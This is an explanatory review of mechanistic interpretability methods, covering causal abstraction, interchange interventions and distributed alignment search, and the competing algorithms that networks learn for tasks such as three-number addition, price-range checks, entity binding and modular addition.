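Causal abstraction distinguishes the left-first and right-first programs by what happens when someone changes their intermediate value. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base, for which both programs output 6. The left-first program stores 1 + 2 = 3 along the way, and the right-first program stores 2 + 3 = 5. An interchange intervention replaces the stored value with the one from a source input:

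| Source | Left-first: stored value and output | Right-first: stored value and output |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 7) | 4 + 5 = 9, then 9 + 3 = 12 | 5 + 7 = 12, then 1 + 12 = 13 |
| (4, 5, 6) | 4 + 5 = 9, then 9 + 3 = 12 | 5 + 6 = 11, then 1 + 11 = 12 |

Only the first source makes the programs' outputs differ. If the base is (a, b, c) and the source is (a′, b′, c′), the left-first program outputs a′ + b′ + c after the intervention and the right-first program outputs a + b′ + c′. These are equal exactly when a′ − a = c′ − c. Going from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 6) raises both the first and third numbers by 3, so the outputs agree. The outputs agree for only 6.7% of all combinations of base and source with numbers from 0 to 9, so sources chosen at random would usually expose the difference. Researchers use the same procedure on trained networks to test one candidate algorithm against another.

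The test gives a definite answer because we decided in advance that each program has one intermediate variable and that we may replace only its value. A translation can undo this. Let T be the value b + c that the right-first program stores, and describe the program instead with the variable

S = a + T − c

The change is reversible, since T = S − a + c. The rule for S becomes a + (b + c) − c = a + b, and the output becomes a + T = S + c, which are the rules of the left-first program. To set S to 9 on the input (1, 2, 3), we set T to 9 − 1 + 3 = 11, and the output is 12, the same as in the left-first program.

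This translation uses only addition and subtraction, so allowing only linear translations would not exclude it. We could instead require a translation to use only the values the program keeps after its first addition. If the right-first program keeps only a and T, it holds 1 and 5 for both (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2). But a + b is 3 for the first input and 4 for the second, so no translation can recover it from a and T. If the program also keeps c, the translation works again. Whether the two programs differ therefore depends on which values we count as available at each stage, as well as on the order of the additions.

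### Comparing all possible implementations

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) use *interpretation* to mean an algorithm described with a fixed set of variables. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. For example, a network whose single hidden neuron computes a + b implements the left-first program. If we match variables only with neurons, it doesn't implement the right-first program, so the two interpretations aren't equivalent.

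Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva use an approximate test that doesn't require knowing either algorithm. They make new versions of each network by altering components that have no effect on its answers. In each round they draw two versions of each network and check whether each network's versions resemble each other more than they resemble the other network. To measure resemblance, they see how well a linear map can convert one set of activations into the other. Each round has two such comparisons, and if s of them favor the network's own version over n rounds, the score is

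congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If a network's own versions are always closer, s is 2n and the score is 0. If they are closer only half the time, s is n and the score is 1, which means the activations don't distinguish the two networks.

They first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers is a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms for it and trained 100 transformers to follow each one. Four of the algorithms sort the list, and two look for duplicates by comparing or counting. All 600 transformers were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the two groups, so the score also reflected how closely related the algorithms were.

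The second test used language models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia. Given a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a model should continue with *Mary*. Earlier studies had found that the two families do this with different circuits. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. These results agree with the earlier studies, but models in the same family also share an architecture and training data, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differ.

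Sun and Toneva also compared next-token prediction with naming parts of speech in GPT-2. Average congruity across all tokens was 0.48. It was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend mostly on grammar, but not for articles or prepositions. The two tasks have different outputs, so the method can be used to look for shared processing even without behavioral equivalence.

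How finely this method distinguishes algorithms depends on which interventions researchers allow. Sun and Toneva prove that some such choice is unavoidable. If two interpretations count as equivalent whenever they match in some set of variables, then all networks that compute the same function are equivalent, because each can be reduced to a model with only an input and an output. They also construct a network that runs two algorithms side by side and averages their answers, and prove that both algorithms are abstractions of it when researchers can intervene only on the input and output. Intervening on an intermediate value can break this match. Suppose we run the left-first and right-first programs side by side on (1, 2, 3) and set a + b to 9. The left-first half gives 12 and the right-first half still gives 6, so the average is 9, whereas the left-first program alone would give 12.

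## Interchange interventions that test one algorithm against another

Sun and Toneva compare networks without knowing which algorithm either one uses. Researchers more often start with a candidate algorithm and test whether a network implements it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) sets out a general procedure for this and explains it with the left-first program for adding three numbers. Its example uses (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source. This pair illustrates the operation but cannot distinguish the left-first program from the right-first one.

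### The procedure

A test of rival algorithms has five steps:

1. Write each candidate algorithm as a causal model with named intermediate variables.
2. Choose pairs of base and source inputs for which the candidates predict different outputs after an interchange intervention.
3. Choose a site in the network where the variable might be, such as the activations at one token in one layer.
4. Perform the interchange intervention on the site and on the matching variable in each algorithm, and compare the outputs.
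5. Compute the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on held-out pairs, meaning pairs that played no part in choosing the site or fitting the alignment map.

The choice of inputs determines how much the test can show. Suppose a language model answers a multiple-choice question, and we want to know whether a site holds the position of the right choice or its letter. In the base, the choices are labeled A to D and the fourth is right, so the model answers D. In the source, they are labeled Q to T and the second is right, so it answers R. If the site holds the position, copying its contents from the source into the base should change the base's answer to B, the letter of the second choice. If the site holds the letter, the answer should change to R, and if it holds neither, the answer should stay D. For this reason, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of this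 kind, uses pairs of inputs that differ in both the position of the right choice and the letters.

Pairs for which the algorithm predicts no change are weak evidence by themselves, since a site with no effect on the output would also pass. Alongside other pairs, they can reveal that a site carries more than the variable being tested. Mueller and colleagues leave out questions that the model answers incorrectly, so their scores don't cover its mistakes.

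### Natural-language inference

Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied the procedure to natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. They used sentences built from a template with many quantifiers and negations. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". They trained two networks on the task. BERT, a transformer pretrained on ordinary text, got 88.5% of the test examples right, and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads words in sequence, got 46% right.

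The candidate algorithm works up a tree. It compares matching words in the two sentences, then matching phrases, then the whole sentences, and at each step determines how the two meanings are related. Suppose the base pairs "happy person" with "happy baker", where the second phrase is more specific, and the source pairs "happy baker" with "baker", where the second is more general. If we copy the source's relation into the base, the network should treat the base's second phrase as the more general one.

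The team tested fourteen such variables, one at a time, in eleven layers of BERT. They took 1,000 examples and ran interventions on all one million ordered pairs. They reported the largest set of examples in which the interchange worked in both directions between every two members, rather than reporting IIA. Within such a set, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network. They found sets of significant size in BERT for almost every variable, and much smaller ones in the LSTM.

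This supports the claim that BERT computes many of the tree's relations on some inputs, but the test was lenient in counting any set where at least one interchange changed the algorithm's answer. Training also made BERT more likely to learn these relations, because it included the relations between matching phrases as extra labeled examples. Without those examples, BERT's test accuracy fell to 54.5%.

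Probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a variable from activations, could read the relation between the two object phrases at nearly every site, but interchange interventions changed the answer as predicted at only a few. To see how this can happen, suppose a small network has three hidden neurons that compute x + y, x + y + z, and z, and only the second affects the output. A probe can read x + y perfectly from the first neuron, although changing that neuron has no effect on the output.

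### Distributed alignment search

The interventions in the BERT experiments copied whole activation vectors. A vector may hold several variables, so copying all of it can change more than the variable under test. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that learns which part of the vector to copy.

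Their smallest example is a network that decides whether two inputs are both 1:

H₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂  H₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂  O = H₁ + H₂ − 1.8

The answer is yes if O is positive. The hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees, so neither neuron holds x₁ by itself. To copy x₁ from a source, we have to find the right direction in the plane of H₁ and H₂ and copy only the hidden vector's component along it. The table gives O for four directions, measured as angles from the H₁ axis. The answer should be yes in both tests, because x₁ becomes 1 in the first and stays 1 in the second.

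| Direction | Base (0, 1), source (1, 1) | Base (1, 1), source (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (H₁ alone) | −0.26 | 0.42 |
| 10° | −0.06 | 0.28 |
| 20° | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 30° | 0.14 | −0.16 |

Copying H₁ alone fails the first test. Turning the direction toward 20 degrees fixes this, but turning it too far makes the second test fail. DAS uses gradient descent to make the same kind of adjustment in a space with many more dimensions.

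For a vector of d activations, DAS learns an orthogonal matrix R with d rows and d columns. Multiplying by an orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, and the transpose of the matrix reverses the operation. Let Q be the first k rows of R, and let h(b) and h(s) be the site's activations on the base and the source. The new activations are

h_new = h(b) + Qᵀ(Qh(s) − Qh(b))

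The k numbers in Qh are the coordinates to copy. The formula replaces the base's values of these coordinates with the source's and leaves the other d − k coordinates alone. To train R, DAS minimizes

loss = the sum, over pairs of b and s, of −log P(y*)

where y* is the algorithm's output after the matching interchange, and P(y*) is the probability that the network gives to y* after the intervention. Gradient descent changes only R. The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed.

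The researcher still has to choose the site and the subspace size k. If k is too small, the subspace may not be able to represent the variable. If k equals d, the intervention copies the whole vector. Standard DAS requires a manual search over k, as *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which makes the choice of k part of training. Each rotated coordinate has a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much of it to copy, and the weights move toward 0 or 1 during training.

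The loss rewards R for producing the algorithm's outputs, so a high score might come from the search itself. Researchers check for this by running DAS with rival algorithms, with random rotations, and on untrained networks with the same architecture. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026), a study of how language models process grammar, also trained control interventions on the same pairs with the labels flipped. If a control does as well as the real intervention, the labels were easy to separate at that site, and the score is weak evidence about the network's own mechanism.

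### Hierarchical equality in a trained network

Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied DAS to a network trained on the hierarchical equality task. The network had three hidden layers and received each object as a random vector. It made no errors, even on objects it had not seen in training.

The experiment tested three algorithms that all solve the task. The first is the XNOR circuit, which checks whether the objects in each pair match and then compares the two results. The second has an intermediate variable only for whether the first pair match, and leaves everything else to the last step. The third stores only the first object and does all the comparing at the end. The table gives the highest IIA in the first hidden layer. Chance is about 0.50.

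| Intermediate variables | DAS | Search over groups of neurons | Neurons closest to the learned rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| First comparison only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| First object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Sets of single neurons failed to match the XNOR circuit, while a rotation matched it perfectly. The last column can contain a higher score because the search over neurons considered only blocks of neighboring neurons. The first two algorithms don't conflict, since the second is the XNOR circuit without B₂. The informative comparison is with the third, which solves the task equally well but scored no better than chance.

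The DAS scores may be somewhat too high because they come from the pairs used to train the rotation and from the best of three runs. In a check on an untrained network, DAS could not raise the IIA above chance when the hidden layers were small, but it could when they were orders of magnitude larger than the input, because a large enough random network contains some directions that happen to change the output as the algorithm predicts.

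A second rotation tested whether the network had computed the comparison at that site. Copying both objects of a pair also copies whether they match, so a site that only stored the two objects would pass the test for B₁. The team therefore looked for the first object alone inside the learned subspace and did not find it (IIA was about 0.50), so the subspace seems to hold the comparison without the objects.

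The same check gave the opposite result for BERT on a simpler inference task. The two sentences in each example differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and some contained a negation, which reverses the answer. In layer 9, DAS found a perfect match for an algorithm with two variables, one for whether the first word entails the second and one for whether there is a negation. But the entailment subspace split almost perfectly into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. BERT was still storing the two words at that site and could work out their relation later. So even an IIA of 1.00 doesn't establish whether the network has computed a variable or only holds what it needs to compute it.

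### Alpaca and the price range

Wu and colleagues moved from small, specially trained networks to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. They told it to say yes only if an item costs between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave it a price. Alpaca was right 85% of the time without any training on this task.

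They wrote down four algorithms that would always be right:

| Algorithm | Variable to copy | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Both limits | Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint | The midpoint of the range, for comparing the price's distance from it with half the range's width | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
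| Whole range | The two limits together | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

One of their pairs shows how the test distinguishes these algorithms. The base has a range of 2.50 to 7.50 and a price of 1.50, and the source has a range of 3.50 to 8.50 and a price of 9.50. The correct answer is no in both. The source's price is above its lower limit, so copying that fact into the base should change the answer to yes, because 1.50 is also below the base's upper limit of 7.50. Copying the source's range leaves the answer at no, because 1.50 is below the new lower limit of 3.50. Copying the source's midpoint, 6.00, also leaves it at no, because 1.50 is 4.50 away from the midpoint and half the width of the base's range is only 2.50.

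A score of 0.70 is only 0.10 above the random baseline. On a scale where the random baseline is 0 and Alpaca's own accuracy is 1, the midpoint algorithm scores 0.40 and the whole-range algorithm 0.48, while the two algorithms that check limits score slightly more than 1. They can exceed 1 because an intervention sometimes leads Alpaca to a right answer it would otherwise have missed. The sites also form a clearer pattern for these two algorithms. The results of the checks are strongest around layer 10, just after the price, and later appear at the final token, from which Alpaca produces its answer.

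Several controls make it unlikely that the search alone produced this result. With a random rotation, the IIA for both limits fell from 0.83 to 0.53 at a site in layer 10, just after the price. In an untrained network with Alpaca's architecture, Boundless DAS reached at most 0.69, close to the 0.66 from always giving the more common answer. Boundless DAS could also make that network favor the words "dog" and "give", but the IIA of the alignments it found there dropped to zero on new versions of the task.

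Alpaca's alignments carried over to new versions of the task. Wu and colleagues trained a rotation on the range 5.49 to 8.49, where the IIA was 0.94, and got 0.95 when they tested it on 2.51 to 5.51. The IIA was 0.83 when they put an irrelevant sentence before the instruction, and also when they asked for "True" and "False" instead of yes and no. On 1,000 inputs that Alpaca got wrong, the IIA was 0.71, which suggests that Alpaca often follows the same steps when it makes a mistake.

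These scores support the claim that Alpaca checks the price against the limits, and they count against the two rival algorithms in the forms tested. Wu and colleagues point out that even an IIA of 100% would identify a correct causal structure but perhaps not the only one, and that they could test only the algorithms they had thought of.

### Newer models and low scores

*MIB* reports results for three newer language models, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 0.5B, on multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects. In the best layer, DAS scored between 91% and 100% for the position of the right choice and between 95% and 100% for its letter. Copying the whole vector worked as well as DAS for the letter, but for the position it reached only 77% in Gemma and 68% in Llama. These models seem to find the position of the right choice first and then look up its letter.

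*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tests two accounts of how a model compares quantities such as 3 kilometers and 500 meters. The model could convert both quantities to a common scale and compare the results, or it could separately track the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units. Interventions on the two differences changed the models' decisions more than interventions on the converted quantities did. This favors the second account, although an exact algorithm would convert the units.

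The results are much weaker for the carry in two-digit addition. Given 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, copying the carry should change the answer from 42 to 32, because the source has nothing to carry. DAS reached an IIA of 35% in Gemma, the same as copying the whole vector, and 65% in Llama, where copying the whole vector reached 45%. Mueller and colleagues regard Gemma's score as chance and Llama's as only a faint sign of success.

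A low score has several possible explanations:

- **The algorithm is wrong.** These models may add two-digit numbers without ever computing a carry.
- **The site is wrong.** Mueller and colleagues looked at only two tokens, the last token of the second number and the last token of the question. Llama reads a two-digit number as one token but Gemma reads each digit separately, so the same site may play different roles in the two models.
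- **The map is wrong.** The carry may be present in a form that no rotation can isolate. In a 2025 competition on this benchmark, methods with nonlinear components did substantially better, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).
- **The search failed.** For the carry in Gemma, a method that simply selects neurons reached 43%, more than DAS. Any selection of neurons is a special case of a rotation, so DAS with a suitable subspace size could have done at least as well.

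*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the carry, using Boundless DAS, in two versions of a model that works through four-digit additions in writing. The intervention produced the exact answer the algorithm predicts on one of 64 held-out pairs (1.6%) for one version and eight (12.5%) for the other. Guessing an exact sum is much harder than guessing yes or no, so these scores are not comparable with a 50% baseline, but they are still far too low to support the algorithm. They don't refute it either, because the search used only 1,024 training pairs, compared with 20,000 for Alpaca, and covered only four layers.

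### Two algorithms in one network

A middling score may also mean that the network uses the algorithm only sometimes or only in part. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They then used DAS to search every layer for each number, the sum of each pair, and the sum of all three.

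Each number was separately available through layer 4, and only the total was left by layer 11. In between, the partial sums all had intermediate scores. The sum of the first two numbers scored highest, probably because a transformer can use information from the first number when processing the second, but not from the third. This ordering favors the left-first program over the right-first one, though neither fits these layers perfectly. The total scored 100% in every layer, which is expected because an algorithm that adds all three numbers in one step has no intermediate steps to test.

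Pîslar and colleagues therefore assigned different inputs to different algorithms. They measured how many inputs they could assign to an algorithm with real intermediate steps while keeping the IIA above a chosen level. On a second task, which used Boolean logic and had 64 possible inputs, one combination covered 75% of the inputs with perfect IIA, while each of its algorithms alone covered at most half. But because they sorted the inputs by which interventions had succeeded, the combination describes where each algorithm works without explaining why.

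Nothing in ordinary training prevents such mixtures. The loss depends only on the output, so it doesn't penalize a network for reaching the same answer in two ways. In a transformer, an earlier variable can remain in the residual stream after the network has computed a later one from it. A network may also need a second method for inputs that the first one handles badly.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found several methods at work together in nine language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The models read lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and then answered a question such as "What does Tim love?" The researchers considered three algorithms:

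- The positional algorithm stores the place of the right clause in the list.
- The lexical algorithm stores the name in the question and looks for the clause that contains it.
- The reflexive algorithm stores a pointer to the answer word itself.

They chose a source for which all three predict different answers: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" Ann is in the second clause of the source, so copying the position should change the base's answer from tea to jam. Copying the name should give ale, which Ann loves in the base, and copying the pointer should give pie.

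The last prediction was ambiguous, since copying the source's finished answer would also produce "pie". The researchers therefore replaced the answer in the source with "cod", which does not occur in the base. If the intervention copied a pointer, the model would be unable to retrieve "cod" from the base, but if it copied the finished answer, the model would still output "cod". The model did not answer "cod" when they intervened at the layer they had been testing, but it did when they intervened one layer later, so the first site held a pointer and the second held the answer.

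In a list of twenty clauses, position almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle. The model's positional information was less precise there, and the other two methods helped it find the exact clause. The reflexive method is necessary because a transformer's activations at each word depend only on that word and earlier ones. For "Who loves tea?", the answer "Tim" comes before "tea" in the list, so the activations at "Tim" cannot encode "tea", which is the word the lexical method would search for.

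Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three in one causal model, which gives the clause at place i the score

score(i) = w₁ × bell(i − p) + w₂ × [i = l] + w₃ × [i = r]

The places indicated by the positional, lexical and reflexive methods are p, l and r. The function bell is a bell-shaped curve that is widest for places in the middle of the list. Each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise. They fitted the weights and the curve to 70% of their results for one of the smaller models, Gemma-2 2B, and tested the formula on held-out results. On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, the formula scored 0.95. The positional algorithm alone, without the blurring, scored 0.44, which is worse than giving every clause the same probability (0.50). Earlier studies had found good support for the positional algorithm, but they used lists of only two or three clauses,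 which have little or no middle.

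## Modular addition and its competing algorithms

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, so (10 + 3) mod 12 = 1. The value of (a + b) mod n is the remainder when we divide a + b by n. Small networks trained on this function have become a standard test case, because researchers can run every possible input and the mathematics is well understood. Researchers still disagree about whether these networks share one algorithm.

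### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition mod 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first the network memorized those pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right too. The team then worked out its method from the weights and activations:

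1. Place each number on a circle. The number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/n and k is a whole number called the frequency. The number b becomes (cos wb, sin wb).
2. Find the point for the sum:
cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb
sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the right answer.

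On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour takes up 30 degrees. The number 10 is at 300 degrees, or (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90 degrees, or (0, 1). Step 2 gives (0.87, 0.5), which is at 30 degrees, the position of 1. In step 3, the answer 1 gets a score of 1, while 0 and 2 each get 0.87.

With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency would give the right answer a score of 1 and its neighbors 0.998. The network widens this gap by adding up the scores for frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is one too high scores −1.97.

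A weighted sum of these five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. This is good evidence for the circles and the final scores. It is weaker evidence for how the network carries out step 2, which Nanda and colleagues assigned to the attention and MLP layers together. Later accounts differ mainly over this step.

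### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They took step 2 to be a real multiplication of one input's coordinates by the other's, which attention can perform. They then trained two transformers on addition mod 59. Model B had ordinary attention, while Model A had constant attention, which always gives both inputs the same weight, so Model A could not multiply them in this way. Both models were right on every input.

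Model A used a method they called the pizza, which starts by averaging the two points. The midpoint lies at half the angle of the sum, or directly opposite, so doubling its angle gives the answer. For 10 + 3, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), at 15 degrees, and doubling this gives 30 degrees. For 7 + 6, which also makes 1, the midpoint is at 195 degrees. Doubling this gives 390 degrees, the same direction as 30. All pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on one line through the center, in two opposite slices of the pizza. The two methods give these scores:

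clock: score(c) = cos w(a + b − c)
pizza: score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the center, which is 0.26 for 10 + 3 and 0.97 for 7 + 6. For opposite numbers, such as 9 and 3, the midpoint is the center, so every answer scores zero. Model A has several circles with different frequencies, which compensate for this. It got 32.8% of the sums right with one circle, 91.4% with three, and 100% with six. The last three circles double the angle between neighboring numbers, so numbers on opposite sides of the earlier circles land close together.

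Zhong and colleagues had checked that the MLP layer doubles the angle, but not how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains the doubling by treating the layer as an approximation to an integral. If the midpoint is at angle t and distance 1 from the origin, a neuron that responds most strongly to direction φ outputs ReLU(cos(t − φ)). Weighting each neuron's output by cos 2φ and integrating over all directions gives exactly ⅔ cos 2t. A real layer has a finite number of neurons, so it only approximates this value.

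Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the methods apart:

| Measure | Model A, constant attention | Model B, learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Gradient symmetry measures whether a slight shift in a's point changes the scores in the same way as a slight shift in b's. The two shifts have the same effect in the pizza, because only the average of the two points matters, whereas the effect of shifting one point in the clock depends on where the other is. Distance irrelevance measures how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. A low value means the score depends mostly on the difference, as the pizza formula predicts.

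These numbers are stronger evidence that Model A uses the pizza algorithm than that Model B uses the clock algorithm. Under the clock formula, the similarity between the two gradients is cos w(a − b), which averages zero over all pairs. Model B's 33% lies between the values for a pure clock and a pure pizza.

The pizza formula also fits Model A's scores better than the clock formula does. On single circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula 75%. The two formulas overlap, and *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that each explains 81% of the variance in scores generated by the other. The 95% that the clock formula explained in Nanda and colleagues' network is therefore too high for a network that uses only the pizza algorithm.

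Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between Model A's setting and Model B's. Networks with weak attention learned the pizza algorithm, and those with strong attention learned the clock algorithm. The transition was fairly sharp and came at a higher attention strength in wider networks. Some networks near the boundary may use the clock algorithm for some circles and the pizza algorithm for others.

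Many of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained used neither method. By the team's strict standard, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones placed the numbers on circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, and the team left the algorithms of these networks for later work. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes circular structure as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

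### Representations and cosets

Modular addition is one example of combining the elements of a group, a set of operations that we can perform one after another and undo. The rotations of a clock hand form a group, and so do the 120 ways of shuffling five cards. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for all finite groups. The network represents each operation a as a matrix ρ(a), multiplies the two matrices, and scores each possible answer c by

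score(c) = trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)

where c⁻¹ undoes c and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos w(a + b − c), so the method of Nanda and colleagues is a special case. In a network trained on the card shuffles, two such representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and removing the rest did not change the loss.

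In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network on the same task. They found no evidence that it multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number, and found that its neurons respond to cosets, such as the set of 24 shuffles that move the card in place 5 to place 1. A neuron can detect whether two shuffles in a row do this by adding two numbers. One depends on the place j to which the first shuffle moves the card from place 5, and the other depends on the place i from which the second shuffle moves a card to place 1.

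| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shuffle, by j | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Second shuffle, by i | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The sum is zero exactly when i and j are the same, which is when the card from place 5 ends up in place 1. ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect them. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of places, are enough to identify the combined shuffle.

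Stander and colleagues checked this account by intervening on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one shuffle's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%, as expected if only a sum of zero matters. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which does not set negative sums to zero. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell, which the matrix account does not predict.

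In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated these interventions on a network that the coset account could not fit and got results in the same direction. Passing these interventions therefore gives the coset account only weak support, although failing them could have refuted it.

Their own account combines the other two. They found that both had described single neurons correctly but not how the neurons work together. In the most common case, each shuffle rearranges five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and the network has a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors. This explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The rarer one needs at least ten vectors, and therefore at least 100 neurons.

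To test the explanation, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues turned it into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network without running every input. For 45 of 100 networks, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy in about a third of the time needed to check every input. A similar program based on the coset account gave no guarantee for any network, although this may partly reflect how they wrote it. They claim to understand only about half of the networks. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) has since provided a theory of why training produces representation-based features. The theory does not rule out the coset account, because the same neuron can fit both descriptions.

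### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

Cosets also exist in modular addition. On a 12-hour clock, 1, 5 and 9 form a coset because they all leave remainder 1 when we divide them by 4. The Chinese remainder theorem uses such sets to split a large problem into smaller ones. Since 12 is 3 × 4, we can find (10 + 3) mod 12 from the remainders we get when we divide 13 by 3 and by 4. Dividing by 3 leaves 1, so the answer is 1, 4, 7 or 10. Dividing by 4 also leaves 1, so the answer is 1, 5 or 9. Only 1 is in both lists, so the answer is 1.

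This does not work for a prime such as 59, which has no smaller factors except 1. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* therefore introduces approximate cosets, sets of numbers to which a neuron responds similarly. For example, a neuron with frequency 17 has the response cos(2π × 17a/59) to a number a. The response is 1 for the number 0, 0.99 for 7 and 52, and 0.98 for 14 and 45, but −0.24 for 1. The numbers with responses close to that of 0 are a few steps of 7 away from it, because 17 × 7 is one more than a multiple of 59. The proposed algorithm uses neurons at each of a few frequencies to pick out approximate cosets that contain the answer, then adds up the results. The right answer gets the highest score because it belongs to all the sets.

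The paper also proves how many frequencies are enough. If we choose m frequencies at random, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm with probability at least p, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2p)) ÷ (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Four frequencies are enough for an even chance of a margin one tenth of the highest possible score when n is 59, and eight are enough when n is 5,900. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of n, as in the exact theorem.

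The evidence covers MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, including both designs that Zhong and colleagues used. Nearly every first-layer neuron's input was close to a wave in a plus a wave in b. Across many training settings, replacing the neurons with fitted waves left the networks perfectly accurate, although the later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of n. When n was 66 (2 × 3 × 11), all the designs used frequencies that give exact cosets more often than others. An MLP with a single hidden layer and no learned encoding of its inputs is an exception, because it uses every frequency (29 for n = 59).

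This is strong evidence that networks of different designs compute with waves, but weaker evidence that they use the Chinese remainder theorem, because the definition of an approximate coset is very broad. The frequency-17 neuron responds positively to 29 of the 59 numbers, and all 29 count as one approximate coset. According to the paper's appendix, every wave-shaped response satisfies its theorem about approximate cosets, so the clock and the pizza, which both consist of waves, were bound to qualify. The preference for exact cosets when n is 66 is better evidence, since nothing in the clock or pizza formula favors those frequencies.

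The universality claim also applies only to networks trained on this kind of task. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that the language model Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

### One algorithm or two

In a second paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), much of the same team, go further and argue that the clock does not arise naturally in practice. They examined the inputs to all first-layer neurons that share a frequency. If each neuron responds to a and b with matching waves, these inputs depend only on the sum of the two points and fill a disc, as in the pizza. If the two waves are unrelated, the inputs preserve both points separately and form a torus, the surface of a ring. Under the conditions of their theorem, the clock's circle cannot occur in this layer.

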